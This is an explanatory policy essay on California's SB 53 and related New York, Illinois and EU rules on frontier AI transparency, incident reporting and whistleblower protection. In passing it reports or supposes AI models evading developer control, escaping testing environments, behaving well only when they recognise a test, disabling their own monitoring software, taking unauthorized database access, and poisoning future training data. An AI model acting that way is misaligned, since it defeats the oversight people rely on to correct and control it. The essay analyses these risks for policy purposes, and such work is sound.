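# Transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in frontier AI policy: why lawyers and safety advocates both backed them, and what they deliver

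## The disclosure measures and the two groups that supported them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. The first American state laws written specifically for them are mostly about information. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. It also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and forbids them from punishing certain employees who raise alarms. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers some of the same ground. Rules of this type are disclosure measures. They make a company reveal information, or protect the people who reveal it, and leave the company to decide how to build its models.

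The supporters of SB 53 want rather different things from regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), ends with a list of them. The list includes Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, all founded out of fear that advanced AI could cause a disaster. It also includes the state's union federation, Oakland Privacy, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law, and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, is also listed.

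The register should be read with some caution. Heavy amendments had been published only the week before, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, so a few of the names may belong to supporters of a stronger bill than the one that passed. The register also doesn't include reasons for support. It is still good evidence of an unusual alliance, but it leaves open why these groups agreed and whether either side has got what it wanted.

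### Two ways of judging a rule

An accountability-minded person judges a rule by whether someone must answer, through a fair procedure, for breaking a duty or causing harm. They ask who owed the duty, who may complain of a breach, what evidence a court or regulator will see, and whether the accused company gets a hearing. An outcome-minded person judges the same rule by how much it lowers the probability or size of harm, above all catastrophic harm. They may prefer a rule that reduces harm but punishes nobody to one that reliably punishes the guilty, if the punishment comes after the damage and changes no one's conduct.

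People who judge disclosure by its outcomes and people who want accountability could disagree about confidential incident reporting. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of safety incidents, for the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. A state could copy the idea for AI, keep the reporting company's name secret, and use each report only to warn other developers. An outcome-minded reader would approve if more reports came in and the warnings prevented accidents. An accountability-minded reader could accept that both had happened and still object, because a company may have broken a duty and no journalist or injured person could see the only record of the breach.

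The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains a version of this trade. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law on the grounds that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This reason for giving up some public accountability is based on outcomes.

These are priorities, and many people hold both. In the findings that open the act, the Legislature wrote that greater transparency can advance accountability and that prompt incident reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to emerging threats. People who mainly want to prevent disasters will often want companies to fear a lawsuit, and those who mainly want accountability will usually want companies' legal duties to be ones that prevent harm. The difference matters when a legislator has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

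Profession does not settle which orientation a person holds, so "lawyers" and "safety advocates" are only rough labels. In November 2026, a panel convened by Newsom made many recommendations, including that state officials have the power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. This rule is concerned almost entirely with outcomes, since officials could stop the system whether or not anyone had done wrong. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, was among those who praised the panel's report. According to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), he singled out its guidance on shutdown powers and its proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. A quotation that reached the press through the governor's office is weak evidence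 of anyone's whole philosophy, but it shows that a legal institute can argue from outcomes.

In the same week, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the suit as seeking to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks that its AI agents carried out. California was thus pursuing both a power to stop future incidents and a judgment on past ones, and nobody seems to have treated these as alternatives.

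### The companies and the risks that SB 53 covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and designed for general use) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The EU's AI Act sets its default threshold for models that pose "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's.

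A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Business groups that wanted changes to the bill quoted this passage to the bill's author. The Legislature kept the revenue test, but it applied some basic duties to frontier developers of every size and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027.

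Catastrophic risk is the narrowest of the definitions, and most of the law hangs on it. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

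- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it meets the harm threshold and involves one of the listed types of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a useful explainer, lists the casualty threshold and the types of conduct as if any one of them were enough. Under the act, a model that escapes its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage could foreseeably follow. The act also excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and losses in share value.

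The definition excludes biased decisions, voice-cloning scams, sexual deepfakes and lost jobs. It would also exclude a chatbot that contributed to a hundred deaths in a hundred separate incidents. This makes the list of supporters more puzzling than it first appears, because privacy and child-protection groups work mostly on these kinds of harm, yet they supported a law that leaves those harms out.

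### Three kinds of measure

The first kind of measure is publication. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A developer that releases a new frontier model must also publish a transparency report about it. The state prescribes no particular safety standard for either document. The committee's staff wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe and justify what they remove. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

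Incident reporting applies once something has started to go wrong. Frontier developers must report four kinds of event, which the law calls critical safety incidents, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The deadline is much shorter if lives are at imminent risk. Members of the public may also report incidents. Cal OES must review the companies' reports and may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Beginning in 2027, the public gets an annual summary with the details aggregated and the names removed.

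Whistleblower protection covers information that a company would rather not publish or report. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who discloses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, and may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The protection applies to disclosures made to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but not to the press. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so knowing about a danger does not by itself qualify someone.

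SB 53 divides the duties by the size of the developer:

| Measure | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A basic transparency report with each new frontier model | A frontier AI framework; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in each transparency report |
| Incident reporting | Reports of critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Regular confidential summaries to Cal OES of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use |
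| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation or silencing contracts; notice to covered employees of their rights | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |

Only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties, which apply to large frontier developers and are capped at one million dollars per violation. Covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves. SB 53 goes slightly beyond pure disclosure because a large developer can be penalized for breaking the commitments it chose to put in its own framework, even if no harm follows.

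### From the California Report to three state laws

SB 53 arose directly from Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice on what should replace SB 1047: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and the final California Report on 17 June. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent for his warnings about AI risk, and Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School were among those who reviewed the draft. The reviewers did not necessarily endorse it, but the group had plainly sought criticism from several directions.

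Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report for the group, called its approach "trust but verify". They argued that the state should trust developers' expertise and have them publish what they know, because developers know more about their models than anyone else does. They thought verification was also necessary because companies have sometimes hidden dangers that only they knew about. The report's historical examples are tobacco companies, which suppressed research on their products, and energy companies, which did not fully share what they understood about climate risks. Bommasani and colleagues said they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. For verification, they relied on outside evaluators, protected whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events. They treated transparency as a means that is often insufficient by itself, and they discussed the charge of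 "transparency washing", the pursuit of openness that changes nothing of substance.

The report endorsed no particular bill. SB 53 adopted much of it, but more of what it said about trust than about verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the Legislature removed that requirement before passage. The final law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, describes SB 53 more favorably, as empowering government bodies to verify the industry's claims and generating evidence for later policy. Both descriptions can be true, but the second depends a lot on what the government bodies do with the information they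 receive.

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, between the California Report and the passage of SB 53. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives providers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. That chapter describes practices for managing risk as well as documenting it, so the code is less purely a disclosure measure than SB 53. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is absent from the Commission's list.

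Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it came into force in January 2026. New York's legislature had by then passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in a version tougher than the final law. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that this version would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to 30 million dollars for repeat violations. The amended law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois came third with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which also requires audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and judges mandated transparency to be the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

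California may soon go further. Besides the shutdown power, the November 2026 panel recommended state safety standards, mandatory testing by licensed auditors, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

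## The accountability case for disclosure

When Newsom signed SB 53, Teri Olle, whose organization had co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement published by the Economic Security Project that Californians now had "the ability to hold AI developers accountable to the public interest". This is a strong claim about a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents and file reports. The claim depends on an argument about evidence. Newsom's working group supplied part of that argument, and legal scholars had developed other parts years earlier when writing about cigarettes and toxic chemicals.

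### From a hidden duty to a provable breach

Disclosure makes safety rules easier to enforce. A legislature could order developers to take reasonable care with dangerous models, but the Attorney General would then have to find out which developers had failed to do so. Outsiders cannot see whether an AI company checked a model for bioweapons knowledge before releasing it, or what it did about a bad result. Bommasani and colleagues point out that officials have limited resources for enforcement and can target them better if they understand how each developer behaves. Officials had little of this information in 2024. On that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the working group cited, major developers scored an average of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models after release.

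A hidden duty can still be enforced when a leak or accident exposes a breach, but this depends on luck and often happens after the harm.

The companies also hold most of the evidence. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, has studied this problem among makers of toxic products since the 1990s. Wagner (2024) argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that many corporations have postponed or reduced their legal responsibility by controlling the research on their own activities. An injured person needs that research before suing, because the complaint must allege that the product caused the injury. A company that controls the research may therefore never have to open its files to a court.

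A company can also avoid finding out whether its products are harmful. Wagner (2004) partly blames the law, which often fails to make companies assess the harm they might do and regulates them more heavily if they do. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner calls this kind of uncertainty "preventable", unlike questions that science cannot settle. A disclosure duty could make matters worse if it covered only what a company already knew, since the company that ran the fewest tests would have the least to reveal. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to carry out the assessments in their frameworks, although they still choose the tests.

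The comparison with chemical makers is imperfect, because AI companies have volunteered some unwelcome findings. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But a company can stop volunteering such findings at any time. In a letter supporting SB 53, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic wrote that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

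Publication also gives outsiders a promise to compare with the company's conduct. A prosecutor could not disprove a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, but a claim that it tests every new model for the ability to carry out a cyberattack is either true or false. Several companies had made such specific promises voluntarily, and the bill's supporters wanted to make them binding. Economic Security California Action's *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025) describes the bill as codifying those commitments. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Senator Wiener said that the bill moved away from liability and toward transparency, and would make the commitments legally enforceable. The act's ban on false statements also covers what a large developer says about carrying out its framework. The obvious way for a company to avoid being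 held to its promises is to make fewer or vaguer ones.

The timing of the record also matters. Whether a company was careless often depends on what it knew, or should have known, when it acted, and after a disaster everyone involved has a reason to remember selectively. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If it redacts anything, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator can later establish what the company was promising on a given date and, if it dropped a promise, what reason it gave.

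The record can also help the company. Bommasani and colleagues expect developers with sound practices to face less litigation if they publish those practices and outsiders verify them. They expect developers with suspect practices to be the most exposed. This counts in favor of the scheme for anyone who cares about fair procedure, because a company that has been careful can produce evidence of it.

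But the company writes all of these documents itself. An employee may know that the testers rushed, or that a manager overruled them, and the company may leave both facts out of its transparency report. The working group found that many existing whistleblower laws would not help such an employee, because they focus on violations of the law. A company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not have violated any law. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so a covered employee who reports a breach of the framework is reporting a breach of the act. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel for reporting and the duty to post notices of employees' rights, but thought the act protected too few people.

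### Tobacco and oil

Bommasani and colleagues use two industries to show what happens when nobody can make a company disclose what it knows. The better known is tobacco. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. That same year, manufacturers were paying for public statements that stressed the uncertainty of the science, while research they funded privately reinforced the link. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required.

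Lawsuits eventually forced the evidence out, but the public health crisis had lasted for decades by the time the four largest tobacco manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general in 1998. The settlement was estimated to cost the companies 200 to 240 billion dollars over the first 25 years.

The oil industry studied a risk to the whole planet rather than to its customers. In a 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the Stanford Research Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and named melting ice caps and rising seas as possible consequences. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, warned an American Petroleum Institute task force that climate change could "bring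 world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the Petroleum Institute published a booklet that favored the continued expansion of fossil fuels and played down the climate risk.

The working group concluded from the history of tobacco that the public needs access to companies' internal research and risk assessments, and that people will otherwise get the information through litigation, late and at great expense. The Assembly committee's staff used the working group's argument to explain SB 53's transparency reports. The oil companies' record led the working group to recommend outside risk assessments, so that firms with a commercial interest in the answer would not be the only ones to see the evidence.

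The two histories are good evidence for part of the accountability argument, but weaker evidence that the public acts once it knows. The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and academic climate scientists were reaching much the same projections as the oil companies, so governments could have acted without seeing the companies' internal records. Those records added proof that the companies had privately known what they publicly denied, which helps anyone trying to hold a company accountable for deceit. It is less clear that earlier access to the records would have saved many lives, though it would have made the industry's public doubts harder to believe.

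### A skipped test

A hypothetical case shows what a disclosure duty adds. A large frontier developer plans to test each new model before release for the ability to break into computer networks without human direction, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. Then a competitor announces a launch date, and the company skips the test and releases its model on schedule. Three months later, a copy that a customer left running unattended breaks into a hospital network and disables it, and several patients die.

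Suppose the state doesn't require disclosure and the company kept its testing plans private. The Attorney General has no obvious case about the skipped test, because no law required the company to run it. The patients' families can sue for negligence, but they don't know that the company planned a test and skipped it, so they can only describe the attack and allege that the company should have been more careful. If a judge lets the suit go forward, the families can demand internal documents and might find an email about the test. If the judge dismisses the complaint for lack of specific facts, they may never learn about it.

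Under SB 53, the company would have had to publish its approach to testing, so the Attorney General would start with two public documents. The first is the framework, which contains the promise. The second is the transparency report, due by the time of release, which must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. If the report mentions no test for cyberattacks, anyone who compares the two documents can see the omission. If it describes a test that never took place, the company has probably made a false statement as well as broken its promise.

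In either case, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the missing test caused the attack or that anyone was hurt, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. An engineer on the testing team could have reported the missing test before the attack, with legal protection. The company would have a defense to a false-statement charge if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, for instance if the manager who signed the report had good reason to believe the test had taken place. This defense would not excuse the failure to run the test.

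The families gain less, since the act gives them no claim to the civil penalty. But in their negligence complaint, they can now quote the company's own view that attacks of this type were a danger worth testing for, and cite the gap in the transparency report. A judge would find it harder to dismiss the complaint as speculation.

The families would still have to prove causation, which means showing that the test would have revealed the model's ability and that the company would have acted on the result. The published threshold helps a little with the second point, because it states the score at which the company would hold a model back, but it doesn't help show what the model would have scored. If the model would have scored below the threshold, running the test would not have saved the patients, and the families would have to base their claim on some other failure.

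### Seeing without controlling

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) criticizes the assumption that people who can see how a system works can therefore govern it. It lists ten limits of transparency, several of which apply fairly directly to SB 53. Exposure may have no effect on an organization powerful enough to ignore it, as with the data broker industry, which has so far withstood calls for openness. If bad conduct continues after everyone knows about it, the public may just become more cynical. Companies can also bury important facts under a mass of trivial ones, and transparency leaves the work of finding and interpreting the important ones to people who may lack the time and training.

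They also object that publishing more about a model may not help others explain its behavior if its builders cannot explain it themselves. When Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, even though they had complete access to the system.

This last objection is weaker against SB 53 than it may seem. Ananny and Crawford were mainly criticizing the idea that people can understand an algorithm by looking inside it, whereas SB 53 mostly makes companies disclose what people did, such as which risks they assessed and how far they involved outsiders. People can establish that a company didn't run a test it had promised without understanding the inner workings of a neural network. Ananny and Crawford also want to hold the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software to account, and a framework that has to describe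 a company's internal governance at least covers more of that arrangement than its code would.

The objection about power is harder to answer, and Bommasani and colleagues largely accept it. They reply that accountability still requires transparency, because even an official with full power to punish would have to know whom to punish and for what. The reply succeeds, but it leaves the much more modest claim that disclosure makes it possible to hold a company to account only if officials have the staff and the will to read what companies publish.

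### What disclosure leaves out

Accountability-minded criticism of SB 53 is mostly about what the act lacks, most often independent checking. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), credits the act with holding companies to their own commitments but objects that nobody has a systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the act as "vague" on accountability, partly because it doesn't mandate independent audits, and concludes that it "merely provides disclosure of intentions". That conclusion is a little unfair, since large developers must also summarize the results of their assessments, although they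 write those summaries themselves.

The July 2025 version of the bill would have gone further by requiring large developers to disclose how much access outside assessors had before release, whether those assessors were independent, and what limits the company had placed on what they could reveal, according to that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Annual audits, which the Legislature later dropped, would have checked whether each company was following its own safety protocol. In the case of the skipped test, an auditor would have asked for the results and found none, without any engineer having to risk a career by reporting it.

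People who want accountability also want remedies for those harmed. In IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, Lily Li, a lawyer and the founder of Metaverse Law, called SB 53's penalty structure a significant change from SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have allowed penalties for harm that resulted from AI, whereas SB 53 penalizes companies for failing to publish, report or keep their promises. Neither kind of penalty compensates victims. Lawsuits can, and they can also improve safety. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that when manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product's safety, litigation is sometimes the only way to encourage them to make it safer. SB 53 may give injured people better evidence for such a suit, but no new right to bring one.

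People who favor disclosure for the sake of accountability also want attention to the everyday harms that fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific report, listed several of these harms, including bias and scams, among the risks with clear and established evidence. SB 53 is instead built around risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, even though they listed the evidence for these as still unclear but growing. That was before the cyberattacks over which California is suing OpenAI, and the evidence on hacking has since become much stronger.

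SB 53 would not have required the company in the invented case to publish or keep a promise to test for racial bias in screening job applicants. If the company had skipped that test, a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but she would have to do so without knowing whether the company had ever planned to test for bias. The patients' families would have been in a similar position in a state with no disclosure duty.

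## The risk-reduction case for disclosure

In the hypothetical hospital case, SB 53 helped the Attorney General and the patients' families after the attack. People who judge the law by its outcomes care more about whether it could have prevented the attack. The company might have run the test if it had known it would have to report the results, or officials might have heard about the model's abilities in time to act. This argument for disclosure starts from how little anyone outside the companies knows, and it depends on somebody acting on what they learn.

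### The evidence dilemma

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

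Requiring developers to publish test results does less harm, if it proves to be a mistake, than requiring them to use a particular safety test. Suppose a legislature mandates a test, and researchers later discover that models can recognize it and behave well only while taking it. Companies will have to keep running the test, and the public will keep trusting it, until the legislature changes the law. If the law instead requires companies to publish results, and the results turn out to be worthless, the companies have wasted some effort, but outsiders have at least had a chance to notice.

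Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same problem from a developer's side. Precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm would be severe. DeepMind chooses to work on some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. It expects to foresee the deferred risks before they materialize, as long as safety research speeds up in parallel.

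Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) conclude in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks. They also warn that calls for more evidence can be used to stall regulation, as they were for tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. A disclosure law is meant to make evidence available rather than wait for it.

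Singer, Bateman and colleagues made this argument for SB 53 in November 2026, describing the act as a way to ease the dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. Some of the risks had already materialized by then, since models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They call the law "a critical first step" and say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

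Their report is the fullest current statement of the case, but some of its authors have ties to the law. Cuéllar co-led the working group that first proposed the approach and has since joined Anthropic, and another author now works at Cal OES.

### Models used only inside the company

A company can use a model internally long before selling it, and may never sell it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. According to the summary of their work in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, companies have an incentive to automate their own AI research because doing so conserves their scarcest resource, research talent, and can put them ahead of competitors without letting competitors or the government see how.

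Outsiders can learn about a public model without the company's help, because users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces none of this information. The internal model may also be more dangerous. Companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may let an internal model edit code or start training runs on company servers, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

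*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that pursued goals its developers did not intend, or that an attacker had compromised, could distort safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code, or poison the training data of future models. The damage could reach the public through a later product even if no customer used the model that caused it.

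SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk from internal use mostly through confidential summaries. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The developer's public framework must also explain how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments themselves public, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

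The summaries matter to outcome-minded supporters because a developer must publish the act's other regular report, the transparency report, only when it makes a model available to a third party. Without the summaries, a company could use a powerful model internally for a year and the state would receive no regular account of the risks.

But Kwon and Casper note that the company doesn't have to send the underlying test data with its summary, so officials must take its account at face value. A quarterly schedule also suits a product better than a system that changes every day. In their example, a company assesses an internal model in January and spends February retraining it and connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it didn't have to disclose any of them at the time.

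The act also gives Cal OES little direction on what to do with the summaries. Its rules for reviewing and passing on incident reports don't mention them. Cal OES can presumably read the summaries it receives, but the act doesn't require it to.

The act also does not specify what a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose which tasks their internal models perform, how long the models run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An official would learn much more from these facts than from a general statement that the company considers the risk low. Some of them could also help competitors, and if a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that developers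 publish only general information and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This supports keeping SB 53's summaries confidential but making them more detailed.

### From a report to less harm

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how this information could reduce risk. The group included academics, policy researchers and staff at Google DeepMind. They wanted developers to report safety information to governments, independent experts and one another, either voluntarily or under a law.

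The most direct benefit is early warning. A developer can restrict its own model but has no authority over a laboratory that sells DNA or a power company with vulnerable software, whereas a government sometimes does. Kolt and colleagues expected that if a developer reported that a model had gained dangerous biological abilities, national security experts would propose further tests or controls. They also wanted reports to include near misses, where something went wrong but caused no harm. SB 53 gives less warning because the Legislature narrowed some categories of reportable incident to events that cause harm.

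Companies can also learn from one another's failures. If a user finds a way around one company's safeguards, the same method may well work on another's. Companies are reluctant to share these failures with competitors, so Kolt and colleagues proposed that only developers who contribute reports should receive them. A report would describe the dangerous use but not how the company had built or trained the model, and it could leave out the company's name. SB 53 did not create an exchange like this. Developers can read each other's published documents and the state's annual summary of incidents, but the summary may lack the detail engineers need to fix a problem.

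Some evidence suggests that outside scrutiny improves safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite a staff member at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States have also found weaknesses in safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their protections. But these testers had access to the systems themselves, so their success is only weak evidence of what an official could find in a written summary.

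Disclosure might also discourage companies from dropping safety practices under competitive pressure, the danger Anthropic raised in its letter supporting SB 53. Kolt and colleagues thought a duty to report test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Such a duty could reduce risk even if no official acted on a report, because the company would change its behavior before reporting.

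Disclosure rules can also discourage testing and open discussion of risk. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post written for people worried about AI risk, one reader argued that the ban on false statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another replied that the law makes them discuss it in their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. That seems right about the formal documents, but a cautious company lawyer might still tell executives to say less in interviews.

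The slowest way disclosure can reduce risk is by helping legislators write better laws. Kolt and colleagues give the example of the EU's AI Act, whose early drafts did not address foundation models. Legislators who know what the models can do are less likely to make such an omission. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) thought SB 53 could be a blueprint for other states and perhaps for Congress.

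California's own next step came after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations that Newsom released in November 2026 also include wider incident reporting. Gillian Hadfield, one of Kolt's co-authors, was among the experts who advised on them. Advocates of disclosure hoped for this sequence of evidence followed by stronger proposals. It is harder to tell whether the experts learned anything from reports filed under SB 53 that they could not have read in the news.

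### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a model used inside a company has twice disabled the software that monitors it, and will cause a billion dollars of damage in six months unless someone intervenes. The chance that disclosure prevents the damage is the chance that the company reports the problem, times the chance that someone acts on the report, times the chance that the action works.

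The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the company has an 80 percent chance of reporting the problem, an official who receives the report has a 10 percent chance of acting on it, and the action has a 50 percent chance of working. Multiplying these gives a 4 percent chance of preventing the damage. If the damage would be a billion dollars, that chance is worth 40 million dollars on average, which could easily exceed the cost of writing the report.

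The table shows what happens when the state improves each factor by 20 percentage points while the other two stay the same.

| Invented case | Report made | Someone acts | Action works | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Better reporting | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| More action on reports | 80% | 30% | 50% | 12% |
| More effective action | 80% | 10% | 70% | 5.6% |

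The smallest factor limits the total most. Perfect reporting would raise the total only to 5 percent, because officials would still ignore nine reports out of ten. If they acted on every report, the total would be 40 percent. Before demanding more reports, a state in this position should therefore fund staff who can understand reports and have the authority to respond.

More reporting could even make things worse. A broader duty to report might raise the chance of a report to 95 percent but bring in so many trivial cases that officials acted on only 5 percent of the reports that mattered. The chance of preventing the damage would then fall to about 2.4 percent.

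The obstacles that Kolt and colleagues listed to their proposal included companies that report inaccurately or incompletely and recipients who lack the capacity to analyze reports or respond to them. They wanted the government bodies that receive reports to have secure systems, technical expertise, legal authority and independence. SB 53's penalties for failing to report mainly affect the first factor, while the second and third depend on what officials can do with the information they receive.

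The calculation leaves out two benefits. A company that fixes its monitoring software to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a problem reduces the risk without any official acting. A legislature might also learn from a report that came too late to prevent the damage.

### When the harm is too fast

Disclosure may be useless against harm that is fast or irreversible. If someone uses a model to create and release a contagious pathogen, the state cannot recall it after receiving a report. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and an attack by an AI system could be over before either deadline. If the damage in the invented example took only a few hours and the response had a 1 percent chance of working, officials would prevent the damage less than 1 percent of the time, even if they acted on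 every report.

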